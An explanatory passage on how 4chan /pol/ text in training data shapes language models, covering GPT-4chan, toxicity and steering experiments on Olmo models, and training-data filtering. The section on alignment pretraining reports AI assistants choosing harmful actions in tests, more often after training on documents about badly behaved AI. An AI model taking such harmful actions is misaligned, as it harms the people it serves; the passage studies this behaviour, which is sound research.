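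This account fits the samples from GPT-4chan fairly well. The model produced a rant when prompted with a greeting at the start of a thread, which resembles its training data, but produced self-help from "The meaning of life", which looks more like the start of a self-help article. Four or five anecdotes can't confirm the theory, but anyone with a copy of the model could test it by checking whether the output becomes less like /pol/ as the prompts do.

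### 4chan text as a small part of pretraining

Developers rarely train a model only on one board. They are more likely to include some forum text in a huge training set, then train the resulting model to be an assistant. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small version of this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using the same /pol/ dataset as Kilcher.

The researchers trained copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, from scratch. Every copy's training data included the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text. They added 4chan posts in steps of five percentage points, from none to 25%, and trained each version twice. They then had the models continue prompts from ToxiGen, the dataset of machine-written hate speech, and used the Perspective API to score the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100.

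They also tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They gave the models a written instruction to be respectful, and they tried steering, which finds the internal directions that distinguish toxic from harmless text and shifts the model's activity along them while it writes. They also used two common kinds of later training, supervised fine-tuning on good answers and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

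| Treatment | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model that wasn't, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after steering and DPO. Strong steering made the 4chan-trained model considerably worse at predicting ordinary web text, but weak steering had almost no effect on this.

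Li and colleagues attribute this to how distinctly the model represents toxicity. A model represents concepts as directions in its internal space, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and any other concept's. In a toy model, entanglement fell as the concept became more common in the training data. A model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity in nearly the same direction as a harmless concept, so that suppressing toxicity also damages the harmless concept.

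Measurements on the Olmo models support the explanation. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity were about one percentage point better at spotting toxic text when 4chan posts made up 25% of the training data. The average gain was small, but Li and colleagues also found more parts of the network where the classifiers did especially well, and steering uses those parts.

Under steering, toxicity was lowest at around 10% 4chan text and rose again above that. Attacks designed to elicit harmful answers also succeeded slightly less often against the model with 4chan text and strong steering (38.5% compared with 46%), but on 200 prompts that gap could easily be chance. Li and colleagues treat 4chan as almost completely toxic, but most /pol/ posts score below the usual toxicity threshold, so their 10% of "toxic data" contains a good deal of small talk. Some of the benefit of adding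 4chan text might come from the contrast between abuse and ordinary chat in the same slang.

The experiment's main limitation here is that it measured toxicity, not opinions. A model can politely explain that a secret group runs the banks, and the Perspective API might score that answer low. DPO could have removed the insults and left the conspiracy theory. Repeating the experiment with questions about conspiracies and immigration would show whether DPO removes stances as easily as rudeness.

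The study also partly supports Delangue's argument for hosting GPT-4chan, which was that studying such data might help researchers reduce its effects. But Li and colleagues needed the /pol/ dataset, which was already public, not Kilcher's model.

### Filtering or adding text in 2026

Work from 2026 generally confirms that removing toxic text from the training data makes a model less toxic or biased before any later training. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrote toxic passages in training text while trying to keep their meaning. Training the largest version of GPT-2 on the rewritten text cut its probability of producing toxic text from 0.42 to 0.18.

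*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) suggests that even a few percent of the training text can affect a small model's stereotypes. When the experimenters removed the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful from a small training collection, the model's measured bias fell significantly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt its performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content itself was responsible.

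These findings don't contradict Li and colleagues, who also saw toxicity rise in untreated models. The disagreement is about what a developer should do when more training will follow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) accepts that models trained on less toxic data are worse at recognizing toxicity, but argues that other unwanted material is different. When the researchers filtered out medical knowledge, the models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well, because it was unfamiliar. The case for keeping some 4chan text in the training data therefore applies only to things a model must recognize in order to avoid.

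The subject of the added text matters as well as its tone. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on general web text and varied the text about AI. They then tested the models as AI assistants choosing between a safe action and a harmful but tempting one. Without added documents, the model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, at about 1% of the training data, raised this to 51%, and adding a similar amount about well-behaved AI systems lowered it to 9%.

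After identical assistant training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. A 1% share of the training text can have a lasting effect on behaviour. But those documents described the role that the test put the model in, and many described the same situations. Posts on /pol/ are mostly about politics and other people, so they give an assistant less guidance about its own conduct.

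After assistant training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI was somewhat better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the same as in the experiment with 4chan text, where early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to remove.

Later training can also bring out what pretraining put in. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers included text meant to give a model certain values from the start. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be chance. After both models had the same kind of assistant training, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. A developer who finds no trace of a forum's outlook in a model before assistant training therefore can't be sure that none will appear later.

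### From GPT-4chan to ordinary assistants

GPT-4chan is a poor guide to how models with 4chan in their training data normally behave, though people sometimes take it as a warning about any such model. It was trained on /pol/ last, with no later training to change its behaviour, and its users mostly prompted it in the board's own format. Forum text is a small part of an ordinary assistant's training data, later training favours a different voice, and users write to the assistant in a chat window.

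GPT-4chan is a better guide to what such models can write. An assistant whose training data included /pol/ threads can probably still imitate them. The study of persona vectors found that later training changes how a model expresses its traits without erasing the underlying directions in its activations. Assistant training therefore makes the model less likely to write like the board, but further fine-tuning may bring that style back.

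When a model is trained on a large mixture of text, its political opinions depend on the whole mixture. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances in several models' training documents with the models' stances on a set of policy issues, and found an average correlation of 0.88. A correlation can't prove that the documents caused the stances. If they did cause them, one board's posts would influence the model roughly in proportion to their share of the text, and an opinion common on /pol/ but rare elsewhere would have little effect. For the Pile, the text GPT-J was trained on, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because too many of the answers were unusable.

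It is just as risky to infer from work on other models that later training could easily correct GPT-4chan. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on data containing 10% 4chan text was easier to detoxify, but steering started to work less well above 10%, and GPT-4chan's last round of training consisted entirely of /pol/ posts. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples, but that model had previously been a well-behaved assistant, whereas GPT-J, the base model for GPT-4chan, never was one. Applying DPO to a copy of GPT-4chan and then testing it with the same statements in threads, questionnaires and essays would show how much of the board's outlook the model had and how much later training could remove.

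Posts on /pol/ don't represent everyone who uses the board. If a developer adds them to a training mix to cover a wider range of political opinion, the data will overrepresent the most frequent posters, include jokes without their pictures, and contain nothing from people who only read.
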